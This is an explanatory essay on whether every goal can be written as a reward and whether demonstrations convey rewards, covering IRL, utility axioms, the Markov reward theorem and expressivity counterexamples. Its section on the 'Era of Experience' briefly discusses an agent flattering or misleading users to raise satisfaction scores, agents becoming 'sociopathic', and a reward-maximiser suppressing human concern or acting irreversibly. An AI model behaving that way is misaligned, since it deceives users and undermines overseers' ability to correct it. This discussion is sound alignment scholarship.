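# Learning Rewards from Demonstrations, and the Hypothesis That Goals Are Rewards

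## Rewards, costs and demonstrations: the two claims

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, called the reward, after each one. The program's task is to make the total reward as large as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a record of behavior, usually a person's, and infers a reward that would explain it.

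Reinforcement learning assumes that one number per step can express a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also assumes that watching people is a sound way to find out what that number should be. These assumptions are often made together, but they are separate claims, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the other.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process, and the usual account of it is Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each step, the agent (the part that learns and decides) is in some state and picks an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns a reward and a new state. The probabilities of the reward and new state are fixed and depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so the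 state has to include everything about the past that still makes a difference to the future.

In one of their exercises, an agent in the top state can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the step back to the top, while going right gives 0 and then 2. The same choice then repeats forever. This task involves no chance, but most do. In another of their examples, a can-collecting robot that searches on a low battery sometimes runs out of power and has to be rescued, which carries a penalty equal to the reward for three cans.

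A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. If we leave out mixtures, the example has two policies, always left and always right. Ranking them takes a single figure for the whole stream of rewards, which is the return. In a task that ends, such as a game, a plain sum will do. In a task that never ends the plain sum is infinite under both policies and cannot rank them. The common remedy is a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes:

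G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. Since the return is the next reward plus γ times the return after that, we can calculate values recursively. Let v be the value of the top state under "always right". The agent returns to the top state after two steps, so v = 0 + γ(2 + γv), which gives v = 2γ/(1 − γ²). The same calculation for "always left" gives 1/(1 − γ²). Right is therefore better than left exactly when γ is above one half. At γ = 0.9, the values are about 9.5 for right and 5.3 for left. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the values are 0 for right and 1 for left.

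In this formalism, a goal is a reward plus a rule for adding it up, so the reward alone does not determine which behaviour is best. Anyone who tries to infer the reward from behaviour has to know or guess the rule.

### Rewards and costs

Optimal control, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems such as robots and chemical plants, addresses the same problem in different terms. Engineers assign a stage cost to each step and minimise the total. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard stage cost that adds a penalty for being away from the target to a penalty for effort. The designer chooses the weights.

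| Reinforcement learning | Optimal control |
|---|---|
| agent | controller |
| environment | controlled system, or plant |
| action | control |
| reward | minus the stage cost |
| value of a state | minus the cost-to-go |
| maximise expected return | minimise expected total cost |

Glossaries for readers who move between the fields, such as those in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), state the correspondence between reward and cost in one line. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*. If the rule for adding up costs is linear, negating each cost negates the total, so the policy with the lowest cost is also the one with the highest reward. Plain sums, discounted sums, long-run averages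 and their expected values are all linear, so the result covers every standard formulation.

Changing the sign to turn rewards into costs doesn't change which policy is best, but adding a constant can. Control engineers often like their costs to be positive, with zero at the target, and may shift every number up or down to achieve this. In an endless discounted task, adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every value, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that ends, the policy affects the number of steps, and so how many times the constant is added. For example, in a maze with a reward of −1 per step, the best policy is to get out fast. If we add 2 to every reward, each extra step earns 1, so the best policy is to stay in.

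Discounting can do similar harm. Georgiev and colleagues give a corridor with positions 0 to 5 and the goal at 5, where a step from position x costs x + 1. Walking from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step for ever, which is worse. But at a discount factor of 0.9, staying has a discounted cost of 10 and walking has one of about 11.4, so an agent that minimises discounted cost never leaves. At 0.95 it walks. They conclude that designers should write down costs with a physical or financial meaning, such as time, energy or money, and stop tuning rewards and discounts until the robot behaves as intended. That is good engineering advice, but it isn't an argument for costs over rewards, because the corridor agent would also stay at 0 if the problem were phrased as maximising negative costs.

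### The reward hypothesis

In a section headed "Goals and Rewards", Sutton and Barto turn this modelling convention into a general claim, the reward hypothesis. They propose that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected value of the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward.

The reward hypothesis makes several assumptions. *Scalar* means a single number, so competing aims must be weighted against each other before the agent starts. *Cumulative sum* means that a course of action is valued by adding up the rewards from each step. *Expected* means that a gamble is worth its average, so a certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2 count the same. *Received* means that the reward comes from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward in the environment even when it happens inside the robot's own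 body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. They also write only that goals can be "well thought of" this way, which is weaker than saying that goals are rewards.

Sutton and Barto support the idea with a list of examples. Researchers have taught robots to walk by giving them a reward proportional to forward motion. An agent in a maze gets a reward of −1 for every step before it escapes, and a can-collecting robot gets 1 for each can. These examples show that the idea applies widely, but they cannot show that it covers every case. In the same chapter, Sutton and Barto concede that their framework may not usefully represent every problem of learning to decide.

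In their chess example, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. Capturing pieces and controlling the centre earn nothing. If the designer rewarded captures, the agent might find a way to take pieces but lose the game. They write that the reward is for communicating what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. Knowledge about how to achieve it belongs elsewhere, for instance in the agent's initial policy or value estimates.

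A reward can also leave out part of what the designer wants. In one of their exercises, a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and its escapes never improve. The designer wanted it to escape quickly, but a quick escape and a very slow one both score 1.

The hypothesis is a stronger or weaker claim depending on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a desired behaviour, meaning a fixed action for each state, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 for the desired action and −1 for any other is enough to express such a goal. This reward specifies only how the agent should act, and whoever writes it must already know the right action in every state. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning uses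 "goal" both for maximising return and for ordinary accomplishments like grasping a spoon.

Theorists have mostly settled on a stricter reading, in which a goal is a preference, meaning a ranking of outcomes or policies. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking. This reading makes the hypothesis a mathematical question, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) answers it by giving conditions on preferences under which the hypothesis holds.

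Sources differ on whom to credit for the wording. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* attributes it to Sutton, citing a 2004 note, the textbook, and a 2017 source by the computer scientist Michael Littman. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021), which Littman co-wrote, calls it Sutton and Littman's hypothesis. The textbook's historical remarks say that Littman suggested it in a personal communication. The hypothesis is distinct from the "reward is enough" hypothesis of 2021, which holds that the pursuit of reward accounts for intelligence and all its abilities. Someone could believe that rewards can express every goal and still doubt that pursuing reward accounts for intelligence.

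### Demonstrations

A designer who cannot write down a good reward may still be able to show the task. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and actions by someone performing it. Textbooks, among them Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, divide learning from such records into behaviour cloning and IRL. (Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, adds a heading for methods that minimise a statistical divergence.)

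In behaviour cloning, the learner fits a rule that predicts the demonstrator's action in each situation, then follows that rule without using a reward. IRL uses the record as evidence to find a reward that would make the recorded actions sensible. The learner then works out its own policy for that reward.

Suppose someone demonstrates the two-way choice from earlier and always goes right. A cloned policy copies this and goes right, while an IRL learner looks for rewards that would make right the better choice. If left gives a reward of a immediately and right gives a reward of b one step later, any pair with γb greater than a fits. If the outcome with the larger reward is then moved to the left branch, the cloned policy still goes right, but the IRL learner goes left, provided that it has tied the reward to the outcome and not to the route.

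Psychologists make much the same distinction in animals. Abel and Ho describe experiments in which researchers move the water in a maze. The researchers infer that a rat had a goal if it soon stops running to the old location, and a habit if it doesn't. By that test, behaviour cloning gives a machine a habit, while IRL, when it works, gives it a goal.

To get from actions to a reward, IRL needs an extra assumption, a behavioural model that links what people want to what they do. The simplest model is that people act optimally. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger, 2019) uses this model in the control engineers' version of IRL, which infers a stage cost. Three people each held one end of a jointed object while a robot kept changing its position. Menner and colleagues assumed that the movements were optimal for some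 cost, subject to some limits on the body, and estimated both the cost and the limits from the recordings.

They first tried the method on a simulated pendulum whose true cost they knew. The motor could exert at most 5 newton-metres of torque. When the method allowed for this limit, it recovered the cost almost exactly. When it did not, it got the cost wrong for the stretches of motion in which the motor was at its limit, because it treated behaviour the controller could not avoid as a preference. With the human subjects, a cost plus a constraint on shoulder movement predicted individual movements with low error. The cost is therefore a good description of how three people move their arms, but this doesn't establish that the subjects were minimising it. The method also lets the researcher pick out the stretches of movement where the optimality assumption fits best.

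### The two claims

The first claim is that rewards can express goals, which is a question about what the notation can represent. The second is that demonstrations are a sound way to convey goals, which depends on what we can infer from them as evidence.

A reward could express a goal perfectly even when demonstrations convey it badly. In chess, a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss captures the aim of the game. But a beginner often loses pieces, and an algorithm that assumed the beginner played optimally would have to conclude, wrongly, that the beginner likes losing them.

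Conversely, a person might demonstrate a task very well while pursuing something that no single running total captures, such as two aims that they refuse to trade against each other at any fixed rate. A cloned policy could still learn the behaviour. Demonstrations can also convey things that aren't rewards, such as the shoulder constraint.

Standard IRL relies on both claims. If no reward can represent the demonstrator's preferences, the algorithm can still return a reward, and the output may not reveal the problem. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* warns users of IRL that the reward may be inadequate unless the person's preferences satisfy the axioms that let a reward represent them. A failure of IRL is therefore hard to interpret, because either claim could be at fault.

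People hold every combination of the two claims. IRL researchers accept both, at least as a working hypothesis, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) comes close to both with its plan to learn a reward from a user's feedback and then train an agent to maximise it. David Silver and Sutton accept rewards but, in a passage quoted in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, expect agents to draw them from measurable signals in the world instead of from human data. Practitioners of behaviour cloning rely on demonstrations and need take no view on rewards. That position is also open to anyone persuaded by *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, which offers proofs that three natural classes of task have no scalar Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step. Some critics reject both claims because they think human purposes are not a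 quantity that people maximise, so behaviour cannot reveal one.

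## The case that every goal can be written as a reward

Defenders of the reward hypothesis build on a theorem from the 1940s. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, their choices amount to maximising the average of some number. If a goal is a preference, as on the stricter reading above, then a number can express the goal of anyone whose preferences meet these conditions. Defenders then have to split that number into one reward per step.

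### Four conditions on preferences

The theorem's four conditions, or axioms, apply to preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. A ranking of the outcomes alone would not be enough. Suppose a commuter ranks the train above the bus and the bus above walking. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, a ranking like this doesn't settle whether to take the bus or a gamble with equal chances of the train and walking, because it leaves out how much better each outcome is.

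*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or likes both equally. Someone offered an apple or a banana, for example, can't answer that the two are impossible to compare. But *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, the fullest modern version of the argument, by Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney, mentions justice and mercy as values that a person might find impossible to rank.

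*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa must prefer tea to cocoa. The usual defence is that a person with circular preferences would pay a penny for each swap around the circle and end up with the original drink and less money.

*Independence* requires that adding the same alternative to both sides of a choice does not change which side is preferred. For example, two identical coins both pay chocolate on tails, but on heads one pays an apple and the other pays a banana. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should want the apple coin, however the coins are weighted. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend this by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, the choice makes no difference. If it shows heads, the choice is between an apple and a banana, and the person already prefers the apple.

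*Continuity* requires that if someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate, some weighted coin toss between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good to them as a banana.

Independence is the axiom that economists doubted most at first, and Bowling and colleagues offer a further argument for it. Independence implies sequential consistency, which means that the better way to continue a history is the same whether that history is one possibility among several or has already happened. People sometimes violate this. For example, a person may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but then take the $100 on day 100 instead of waiting. Few would defend that switch as part of a goal. The argument supports independence only partly, since someone could accept sequential consistency and still reject the stronger axiom.

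Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, a number for each outcome, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof constructs these numbers. For the commuter, we can give the train, the best outcome, a utility of 1 and walking, the worst, a utility of 0. By continuity, some chance of the train, with a walk otherwise, is exactly as good as the bus. If that chance is 70%, the bus has a utility of 0.7. An even chance of the train or a walk has an expected utility of 0.5, so the commuter takes the bus. The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. We can change the zero point and the size of the unit, as we do when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, without changing which lottery the commuter prefers.

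This answers a common worry that the word "expected" in the reward hypothesis implies indifference to risk. The averaging applies to utility and not to money, so the utilities can already reflect a person's caution. If someone would take a sure million over an even chance of three million or nothing, three million has less than twice the utility of one million for them, counting from the utility of nothing. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) starts from the same theorem but covers goals in which one aim takes absolute priority over another, which need a weaker set of axioms.

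### From single choices to histories

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes a long sequence of choices, so the outcomes have to be sequences too. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference over histories, which are finite runs of observations and actions, and over lotteries of histories. The preference doesn't depend on the environment. The environment determines which histories can happen and how likely they are, and the agent has to work out how to get the good ones. They count one policy as at least as good as another if it produces a lottery at least as good at every history length beyond some point. This definition covers both tasks with a deadline and tasks that never end.

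With this set-up, the four axioms are enough for a weak version of the reward hypothesis. Every history has a utility, so we can define the reward for a step as the amount by which that step raises the utility. The rewards then add up to the utility by construction. If one slice of cake is worth 5 to a guest and two slices are worth 7, the first slice earns a reward of 5 and the second earns 2.

But the reward for a slice now depends on how many slices came before, and in general it could depend on the agent's entire history. An agent with limited memory might be unable to compute it. So we need to know when a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, is enough.

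*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) took the first step towards an answer by showing that the standard formula is too rigid. In its example, someone walks along a cliff for ever on one of three parallel paths, and can jump down to the next path but never climb back. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Pitis also gives utilities to four routes that include jumps. These preferences don't look irrational, yet no reward with a fixed discount factor reproduces them when the three paths are the only states. Under a fixed discount factor, the value of staying on a path for ever determines the reward for one step along it, and that reward constrains the value of every route that follows the path for a while before jumping. At a discount factor of 0.9, rewards that fit five of the seven routes value the other two at −30 and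 −20, which puts them in the wrong order.

Pitis then proposed seven axioms for a rational agent's preferences. Four are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and the other three concern time. The agent must not care what a policy would do in situations that never arise. Its ranking of plans just before an action must agree with its ranking just after. The value of following a policy for some number of steps and then switching to another must approach the value of following the first policy forever as the number of steps grows. Pitis showed that these axioms imply that the utility of a situation is a reward plus a discount factor times the expected utility of what follows. This discount factor can vary with the state and action, and it can exceed 1 on some steps, provided that the future is still discounted in the long run.

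There is some comfort in the paper for users of the ordinary formula. For any fixed discount factor γ, Pitis shows how to build a reward that makes the right policy optimal and gives it the right value. If U\* is the utility of acting optimally, the reward is

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ × (expected U\* of the next state).

For any agent that satisfies the axioms, some reward explains its best behaviour, so IRL can always succeed in this sense. But the same reward may rank inferior policies wrongly, as in the cliff example. Pitis takes this seriously because an agent with limited abilities may never find the best policy, and must then rely on its ranking of the others.

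Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh simplified the analysis by adding one axiom at a time to the original four. Under *memorylessness*, the past doesn't affect how someone ranks possible futures. This axiom allows something more general than a Markov reward, since every step can have both a reward and a multiplier on the value of everything after it.

Suppose a tourist chooses between a hike and a museum in the morning, and between a concert and a film in the evening. The hike is worth 1 and the museum 0, while the concert is worth 5 and the film 4. The hike is so tiring that whatever follows it counts for only a tenth as much. The hike and concert together are therefore worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while the museum and film are worth 4. The tourist prefers the hike alone to the museum alone, and prefers the concert to the film after either, but would rather have the museum and film than the hike and concert.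 These preferences are memoryless, but no plain sum of rewards can express them.

A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom, *additivity*, under which we can judge each part of a history without knowing the rest. An even stronger axiom applies when only the final result counts, as in tennis or freestyle swimming but not in figure skating or diving. Under that axiom, the utility of a history is the value of its last state minus the value of its first.

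### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues bring these cases together under one axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the step t followed by the history A. The idea is that putting t in front of two histories shrinks the gap between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. If we had utilities, we could write

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

An axiom about preferences can't refer to utilities, so this condition is restated as a requirement that the person be indifferent between two lotteries. The first gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise. The second gives t·B with the same probability and A otherwise.

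The axiom is easiest to picture when γ(t) = 1. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a person sees a good film (A) or a dull one (B), and let t be an hour in a queue. The axiom requires the person to be indifferent between queuing only if the coin picks the good film and queuing only if it picks the dull one. The chance of queuing is the same either way, and which film the wait delays must not matter.

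Their Markov reward theorem then states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t), both depending only on the latest step, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h, and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The empty history has a utility of 0.

Suppose that A is a trip to the coast, with u(A) = 10, and B is a trip to the next town, with u(B) = 4. Let t be a late dinner the night before, and suppose that u(t·A) = 8 and u(t·B) = 5. The dinner reduces the gap between the trips from 6 to 3, so γ(t) = 0.5. Subtracting the discounted value of trip A from u(t·A) gives the reward, r(t) = 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3. Trip B gives the same reward, 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. So the dinner is worth 3 in itself and halves the value of whatever comes next.

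We can also check that the two lotteries are worth the same. Since 1/(1 + 0.5) = ⅔, one is worth ⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × 4 = 6⅔, and the other is worth ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 10 = 6⅔.

With only two histories, the numbers were bound to fit, because two equations can always be solved for two unknowns, though the discount could still have fallen outside the permitted range. The axiom starts to constrain the traveller's preferences when a third history is added. The dinner followed by a trip worth 6 has to be worth exactly 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6, and the dinner followed by nothing has to be worth 3. If the traveller rates either differently, no Markov reward over these steps fits, and some preference in the set violates the axiom.

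Applying the formula repeatedly gives the utility of a whole history:

u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

If γ(t) is the same for every step, this is the discounted return from the previous section. If γ(t) is always 1, the return is a plain sum of rewards, and in tasks that never end, the policy with the higher average reward eventually accumulates more. If γ(t) is 0 at certain steps, each of those steps ends an episode. The preference determines which of these formulas applies, although the choice usually looks like a technical decision by the designer.

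| Condition added to the original four | Utility of step t followed by history h |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), where m(t) is any positive number |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |

Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for finding the reward. It sorts the possible steps by preference and places each one on a scale between the best and the worst by searching for break-even gambles. It finds the discount by comparing doing a step once with doing it twice. The dinner is worth 3, so two dinners in a row are worth 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, and 4.5/3 − 1 recovers the discount of 0.5. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible observation-action pairs, which is efficient in theory. But a robot with a camera has an astronomical number of possible observations, and a person would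 have to answer questions about gambles on all of them.

The theorem has a formal version in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This leaves little room to dispute the deduction, so a critic has to dispute the premises. Anyone who thinks that some goal cannot be a reward must identify the axiom it breaks, or deny that the goal is a preference over histories at all, and then explain why it is still a sensible goal. Some critics have offered goals that break an axiom for what look like good reasons, and others have argued that human purposes are not preferences.

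A defender can also handle goals that seem to depend on the past by including more of the past in the state. The cake-eater's reward becomes Markov once the state includes the number of slices eaten. In Pitis's general method, histories count as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about the future. This always works in principle, but it can turn a finite number of states into uncountably many, which is too many for any agent to learn from. Defending the hypothesis this way therefore makes it less useful.

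### Whose goal it is

The word "received" in the reward hypothesis leaves open who computes the reward. Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals from objective ones. When a goal is subjective, the agent has the preference and can compute the reward from its own observations. When a goal is objective, a designer has the preference and sends the reward to a separate learning agent.

The designer may see things that the agent does not. For example, a cleaning robot may have a forward-facing camera, while its owner can see the whole room. If the owner wants the whole room clean, the robot may be unable to compute the reward from what it sees, however good its memory. But the theorem only requires the axioms to hold for the owner's preferences over the owner's observations. If they hold, the owner can send the robot rewards with the discount already applied, and the robot needs only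 the usual stream of numbers.

Most practical work, including IRL, has this second form. Bowling and colleagues list demonstrations among the ways a designer might express a preference, alongside rankings of behaviour and open-ended interaction. In all these cases, their theorem addresses whether the reward exists, but not whether a demonstration would convey it.

Bowling and colleagues use a similar distinction to answer the most obvious objection, that people are not rational. Psychologists, above all Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, have documented many ways human choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from acting on it. A smoker who wants to quit may have consistent preferences about the future and still light a cigarette. Pitis makes the same argument about discounting. A review of the economic evidence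 found little support for the standard model as a description of what people do, and Pitis answers that limited minds are bound to fall short of a standard of rationality.

The reply works well for the smoker. It works less well when people's stated preferences are inconsistent, as when they reverse their answer to a reworded question. Bowling and colleagues say that their theorem assumes people can express their goals rationally. The reply also makes it harder to learn rewards from demonstrations. The wider the gap between what people want and what they do, the less evidence about behaviour can count against the reward hypothesis, and the less a machine can learn about the reward from what people do.

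### Reward as a source of intelligence

The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Bowling and colleagues observe that if he was right and every goal can be written as a reward, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. This implication explains some of the enthusiasm for the reward hypothesis.

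*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the bolder claim mentioned earlier, that the pursuit of reward accounts for intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skill. In one example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. In another, a robot whose only reward is a clean kitchen may learn enough about people to encourage the children to make less mess. The squirrel and the robot need these abilities because the world is difficult, even if the reward is simple.

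"Reward Is Enough" proposes that the abilities associated with intelligence would emerge from almost any reward, without a designer having to give each ability its own reward, such as one for every grammatical sentence. Its example is an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this really well, the agent might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and found a pebble-collecting corporation.

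This claim could be true even if the reward hypothesis were false, since the pebble agent could become highly intelligent even if another goal, such as justice, could not be expressed as a reward. Silver and colleagues offer only a conjecture about how fast an agent would learn. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi from a reward for the final result alone and discovered new opening sequences in Go. The evidence is impressive, but board games have exact rules and an undisputed reward.

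If nearly any reward would produce intelligence, as the pebble example suggests, then an agent's intelligence is no sign that its reward was a good one. Silver and colleagues say that intelligence may often emerge independently of the goal, so someone still has to choose the goal.

They don't think records of human behaviour could replace the reward. A large collection of films of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. They argue that behaviour cloning also assumes a teacher who faces the same problem as the learner and whose actions are available to copy. A baby watching its mother has no record of her actions and has to work out how her body corresponds to its own. People can even learn without a demonstrator, as when a log that has fallen across a stream gives them the idea of a bridge. They think an agent would learn to use other people's behaviour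 because doing so brings more reward, and would treat that behaviour as part of its environment.

### Where the reward should come from

Two of the same four researchers later addressed where the reward comes from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI has relied too heavily on human data, and that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Sutton was blunter in a talk in Singapore, where he predicted that people will one day see large language models as a "momentary fixation of the world", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*.

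Silver and Sutton criticise what they call human prejudgement. If an expert marks an AI's proposed cake recipe before anyone has baked the cake, the reward reflects what the expert expects. An agent trained this way can't discover a recipe that is better than the expert realises. The alternative is a grounded reward, which measures what happened. Silver and Sutton list dozens of possible signals, including exam results, heart rate, crop yields, profit and carbon dioxide levels.

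A person can also supply a grounded reward, by eating the cake and reporting whether it was good, so the proposal is not to remove people from the process. A person's judgement is grounded when it comes after the consequences rather than before them.

Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. AlphaProof supports the claim that experience can take an agent far beyond its human examples. It is weaker support for rewards based on heart rate or profit, because a formal proof is either valid or not, whereas a good heart rate is only a rough sign of good health.

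Silver and Sutton recognise that a single fixed signal would be a poor guide to what a user wants. They suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number as the reward. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user later seemed unhappy, that feedback would adjust the combination. The top level of optimisation would target the user's satisfaction and the lower level the measured signals, with a small amount of human data guiding a large amount of learning.

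This is in effect a way to learn a reward from people's reactions rather than their demonstrations. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton accept that one could regard the user's feedback as the agent's real reward and the measured signals as a means to it. The plan therefore depends on whether reported satisfaction is a good enough measure of what the user wants. An agent could raise it by helping the user, but also by flattering or misleading them.

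The best-known published objection comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes agrees that powerful future systems will probably resemble earlier reinforcement learning agents more than language models, but rejects the suggestion that researchers already know, at least in outline, how to make such systems obey people or care about them. In the discussion below the post, Byrnes expects such an agent to be "sociopathic", whether it thinks explicitly about its reward or has come to find ruthless behaviour natural. Byrnes is more worried about systems that get nearly all of their behaviour from reinforcement learning than about language models with a little of it added.

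Byrnes accepts that reward can account for human motives. One reader gave the example of a captured revolutionary who chooses to die under torture rather than give up a secret, and so seems to resist reward. Byrnes answered that the wish to be liked and admired is also an innate reward, and that for this prisoner it may outweigh the pain. On this view, the human brain is a kind of reinforcement learner with social instincts built into its reward function. The problem with the plan in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* would then be that it proposes the wrong reward, and that nobody yet knows how to write the right one.

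Silver and Sutton do not appear to have replied to Byrnes in print. Their original chapter comes closest to an answer. In it, they argue that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. In their example, if an agent were maximising paperclip production, signs of human concern would lead to a change in its reward long before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, and they admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

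The comparison is partly fair, since companies and governments do run on imperfect targets that they keep adjusting. But it assumes that the concern shows up in time, that the agent cannot suppress it, and that the damage so far is repairable. Byrnes also expects agents that never stop learning, and thinks most unfamiliar situations would soon become familiar to them, but names irreversible actions as one of the exceptions.

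## The case that some goals cannot be written as a reward

Critics of the reward hypothesis look for goals that seem reasonable but that no reward can express. If such a goal breaks the fifth of Bowling and colleagues' five axioms, temporal γ-indifference, a designer can repair the failure by giving the agent more memory. If it breaks one of the four older axioms, memory alone isn't enough, because there is no utility for the rewards to add up to.

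### Tasks that depend on what came before

Suppose a guest is going to two parties and can bring wine or flowers to each. The guest wants to bring wine to one and flowers to the other, and doesn't mind which party gets which. Let w₁ and f₁ be the rewards for wine and flowers at the first party, and w₂ and f₂ the rewards at the second. The acceptable plans are worth w₁ + f₂ and f₁ + w₂. The unacceptable ones are worth w₁ + w₂ and f₁ + f₂. Each pair adds up to w₁ + f₁ + w₂ + f₂, so if the acceptable plans are worth 10 each, the unacceptable ones must add up to 20, and at least one of them is worth 10 or more. No choice of rewards makes both acceptable plans worth more than either unacceptable one. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks the second party's rewards by the same factor in all four plans.

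Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this task, with two states, two actions, and the instruction to take a different action in each state. The agent's actions may also affect which state comes next, so the simple sum is no longer enough to show that the task can't be expressed as a reward. They prove that it still can't be, whatever the discount factor and whatever the actions do. An agent can always get from a worse policy to the best one by changing its action in one state at a time, without losing value at any step. But on the way from one acceptable policy to the other, it has to pass through an unacceptable one, which must then be at least as good as the acceptable policy it started from.

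Abel and colleagues gave a more natural example when they announced the work. A robot has to go all the way round a grid, clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position doesn't reveal that.

These tasks violate temporal γ-indifference. Under that axiom, a first step can weaken the preference between two continuations but can't reverse it. But the guest prefers to bring flowers to the second party after bringing wine to the first, and prefers to bring wine after bringing flowers.

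In another counterexample from Abel and colleagues, an agent starts on the left and stays there if it takes the action the designer wants. The designer also wants a particular action on the right. No reward can rank a policy that chooses the wanted action on both sides above one that goes wrong only on the right, because the agent never gets there under either policy. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* rules this case out by assuming that people judge policies by the histories they produce, and Pitis has an axiom to the same effect. This is a fair way to dismiss the example if a goal is an outcome, but it's less convincing if the designer cares about what the agent is disposed to do. An employer might well prefer a cashier who wouldn't steal from an unattended till, even in a shop where somebody is always watching.

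Abel and colleagues also tried to find out how common inexpressible tasks are. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Requiring one policy to be worth more than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming, a standard method, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. The number of inequalities is manageable because it's enough to compare the acceptable policies with unacceptable ones that differ from them in a single state.

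They ran this procedure on small random environments, usually with four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies. For each data point they drew 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, usually two. They varied six things, including the number of states, the discount factor and the randomness of the agent's movements. In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be written as a reward. The share of tasks that could be written this way fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. It was higher when the acceptable policies only had to beat all the others than when they also had to tie for first place.

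The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are common among possible tasks, but not that they are common among the tasks people set, because people rarely want a random pair of policies. Abel and Ho later summarised the theorem behind the experiment as covering every finite environment. That summary is too broad, because in an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any such task.

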